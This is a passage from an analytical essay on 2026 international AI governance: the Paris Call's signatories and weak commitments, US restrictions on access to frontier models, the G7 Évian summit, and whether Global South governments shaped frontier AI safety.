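Under the second commitment, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The shutdown promise leaves the company in control of the switch, whereas Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her own government to have one. Governments also recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This is close to Mottley's demand that developers pay for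 such damage, but it predates her summit by two weeks and gives victims no right to compensation.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as the first to sign: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the Call for Control at its launch. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed, along with four research and civil society organisations. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. According to Macron, 18 heads of state and government had signed by 23 November.

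The published copies differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Verification is one of the hardest subjects in AI agreements, so governments may have argued about the word until the end. The word appears only in the preamble, and none of the three commitments creates a verification body.

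The United States took part in the talks but did not sign the Paris Call, and Google, Meta and China did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, did sign it, and it was the only one of the autumn's appeals that they themselves endorsed.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration was too weak. The developers agreed to no shared risk limits, so they can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Chesterman also considers the lack of red lines the main gap in global AI governance, particularly for AI that people could not control or contain. The counterargument is that common tests have to come first, because a limit is meaningless if each company measures risk differently. But that argument holds only if governments return to limits after they have agreed on tests.

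Bahrain and Sierra Leone could benefit in practice from the first commitment. The text mentions the role of the international network of AI institutes in making test results accessible to "countries across different regions", and neither country belongs to that network. A public repository would give Sierra Leone's officials results they could not have produced themselves. Neither government is known to have proposed the repository or demanded anything of the developers.

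### Who could use the most capable models

Access to frontier models became a diplomatic subject in its own right in 2026, because developers and the US government began withholding some of them. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky for general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The named partners were American and included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model.

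An organisation with access could look for flaws in its own systems before attackers found them. No government, bank or electricity company from the Global South was among the named partners. Such organisations could benefit indirectly, since a bank in Nairobi that uses Microsoft software receives the same fixes as a bank in New York. But those fixes would not cover software that the Kenyan bank or its suppliers had written themselves.

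The US government then restricted access much more broadly. A June directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Anthropic took both offline to comply, although it did not think the security concern justified this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company suspended them entirely for several weeks, so American customers lost access too. By late July, the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency.

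| Group | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| US government | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
| Selected American companies and one American bank | Mythos Preview from April |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, for testing |
| Foreign users, including those in allied countries | Barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |
| Governments, banks and infrastructure operators in the Global South | None among the named partners for Mythos Preview; also barred in June |

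The directive came days before the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June in Évian, France, and overshadowed its discussion of AI. Macron made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself. He warned that American companies could lose value if customers saw that access could be switched off, and promised more money for French AI. Altman wanted an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.

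Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt were guests at the G7 summit, where they could talk to developers as well as governments, an opportunity the main UN meetings rarely offer at that level. But DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about access. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted AI's benefits to remain accessible to all countries. Macron mainly argued for cooperation among democracies and wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. He said several democratic powers would start building a platform for common standards in the following months.

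A club of democracies would help some Southern countries and leave out others. India and Brazil would have a good claim to membership, while Egypt and the Gulf monarchies would have a weaker one. Macron did not limit the Paris Call to democracies, and Bahrain was among the first to sign it.

The companies were a more obvious link between the Évian and Paris meetings than the guest governments were. Eight of the ten companies on the first Paris list had sent their leaders to Évian, but none of the five guest countries, which included Kenya and Brazil, was among the first nine governments to sign.

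Even close allies had little influence on the American restrictions. The president of France could not obtain a promise of access at his own summit, and Rwanda or Bangladesh would have had even less chance of one. The Emirates got easier access to chips in July, but a chip licence does not oblige a developer or the US government to supply the best model to run on those chips.

### Applying the test of influence

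The results look better if the claim can be about anything related to AI, and worse if it has to be about frontier safety.

| Level | Best claim on any AI subject | Result | Best claim on frontier safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | India made access to AI the centre of the New Delhi summit | Passes | Barbados brought AI safety to the Caribbean | Passes for one meeting |
| Wording | India added its charter on access to the New Delhi declaration | Passes | South Africa and Kenya shaped the Call for Control | Unproven |
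| Institutions | Southern votes secured the appointment of the UN panel | Passes for the group | Kenya wrote fraud tasks for a joint test of AI agents | Plausible |
| US policy | The Emirates won easier access to chips | Passes | None known | – |
| Conduct of developers | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok until it had better safeguards | Nearly passes | None known | – |

The Grok bans are the closest any Southern government has come to changing a frontier developer's product, though they coincided with pressure from Britain, the EU and California. The governments used access to their markets as leverage, rather than a declaration.

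No cases are known, but some may exist, because developers rarely explain why they changed a model and a request from an Indian or Emirati official might never become public. But governments that influence a powerful company usually have a reason to tell their voters, so a large success would probably have come out.

### The case that breadth mattered

Defenders of wide membership can cite a documented link between Global South governments and the developers. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control in September. The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, cited it in November as part of the groundwork for cooperation. A demand supported by African presidents thus reached two leading developers in seven weeks.

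Their signatures may have mattered even if they wrote none of the text. Critics could easily portray a call for mandatory testing from Europe and Canada alone as an attempt by rich countries to hold others back. That is harder when Ramaphosa and Kenya's president, William Ruto, are among its first supporters. South Africa and Kenya have also signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so they could raise the same demands in a group that includes China.

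Direct contact with developers is also increasing. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. According to Brookings, they include leaders from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which has little to do with frontier safety, but a president who meets these executives regularly can raise other subjects.

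Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions need a crisis, as the UN's founding needed the Second World War. If a serious AI accident occurs, governments will look for a text that already has broad support. The Call for Control would be an obvious candidate, and its provisions on access to expertise would be much harder to add during an emergency. Some participants in a Brookings discussion in July saw the UN Global Dialogue as the first real opportunity for Southern governments to shape AI governance, though others found it too abstract.

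### The case that it did not

Sceptics can apply the test's third question to the whole period since 2023. Without any Southern or Middle Eastern participation, the EU and Californian laws, American access to models before release and the companies' first safety frameworks would probably look much the same. The absence of the EU or the United States would have changed these results. Britain's absence probably would have too, because it built the first government institute for testing and persuaded more companies to publish frameworks.

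The link through the Paris Call is weaker than it first appears. Norway and Finland wrote the Call for Control and could have launched it with only European, Canadian and Australian signatures. It had more Southern governments behind it than the Paris Call did, but no companies. Macron got companies to sign the Paris Call, which softened the earlier text's main demands. It replaced mandatory testing with support for evaluation "where appropriate", and the international institution with a promise to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" would help.

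The June directive is the most striking evidence for the sceptics. The US government took two of the world's most capable models out of use within days, without a summit, vote or coalition, whereas the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi have never delayed a model. Washington acted to protect its own security, and nobody outside the United States could make it include or exempt a particular country.

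The sceptics have better evidence about what developers do today, but their case is weaker on what happens next, because the Paris Call created promises that outsiders can check. If the public repository appears, Sierra Leone's officials will be able to see whether it contains tests of new models or only results that the companies had already published. They will also be able to check how developers handle incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a system in Freetown, the developer should warn the government there, even if no law requires it to.
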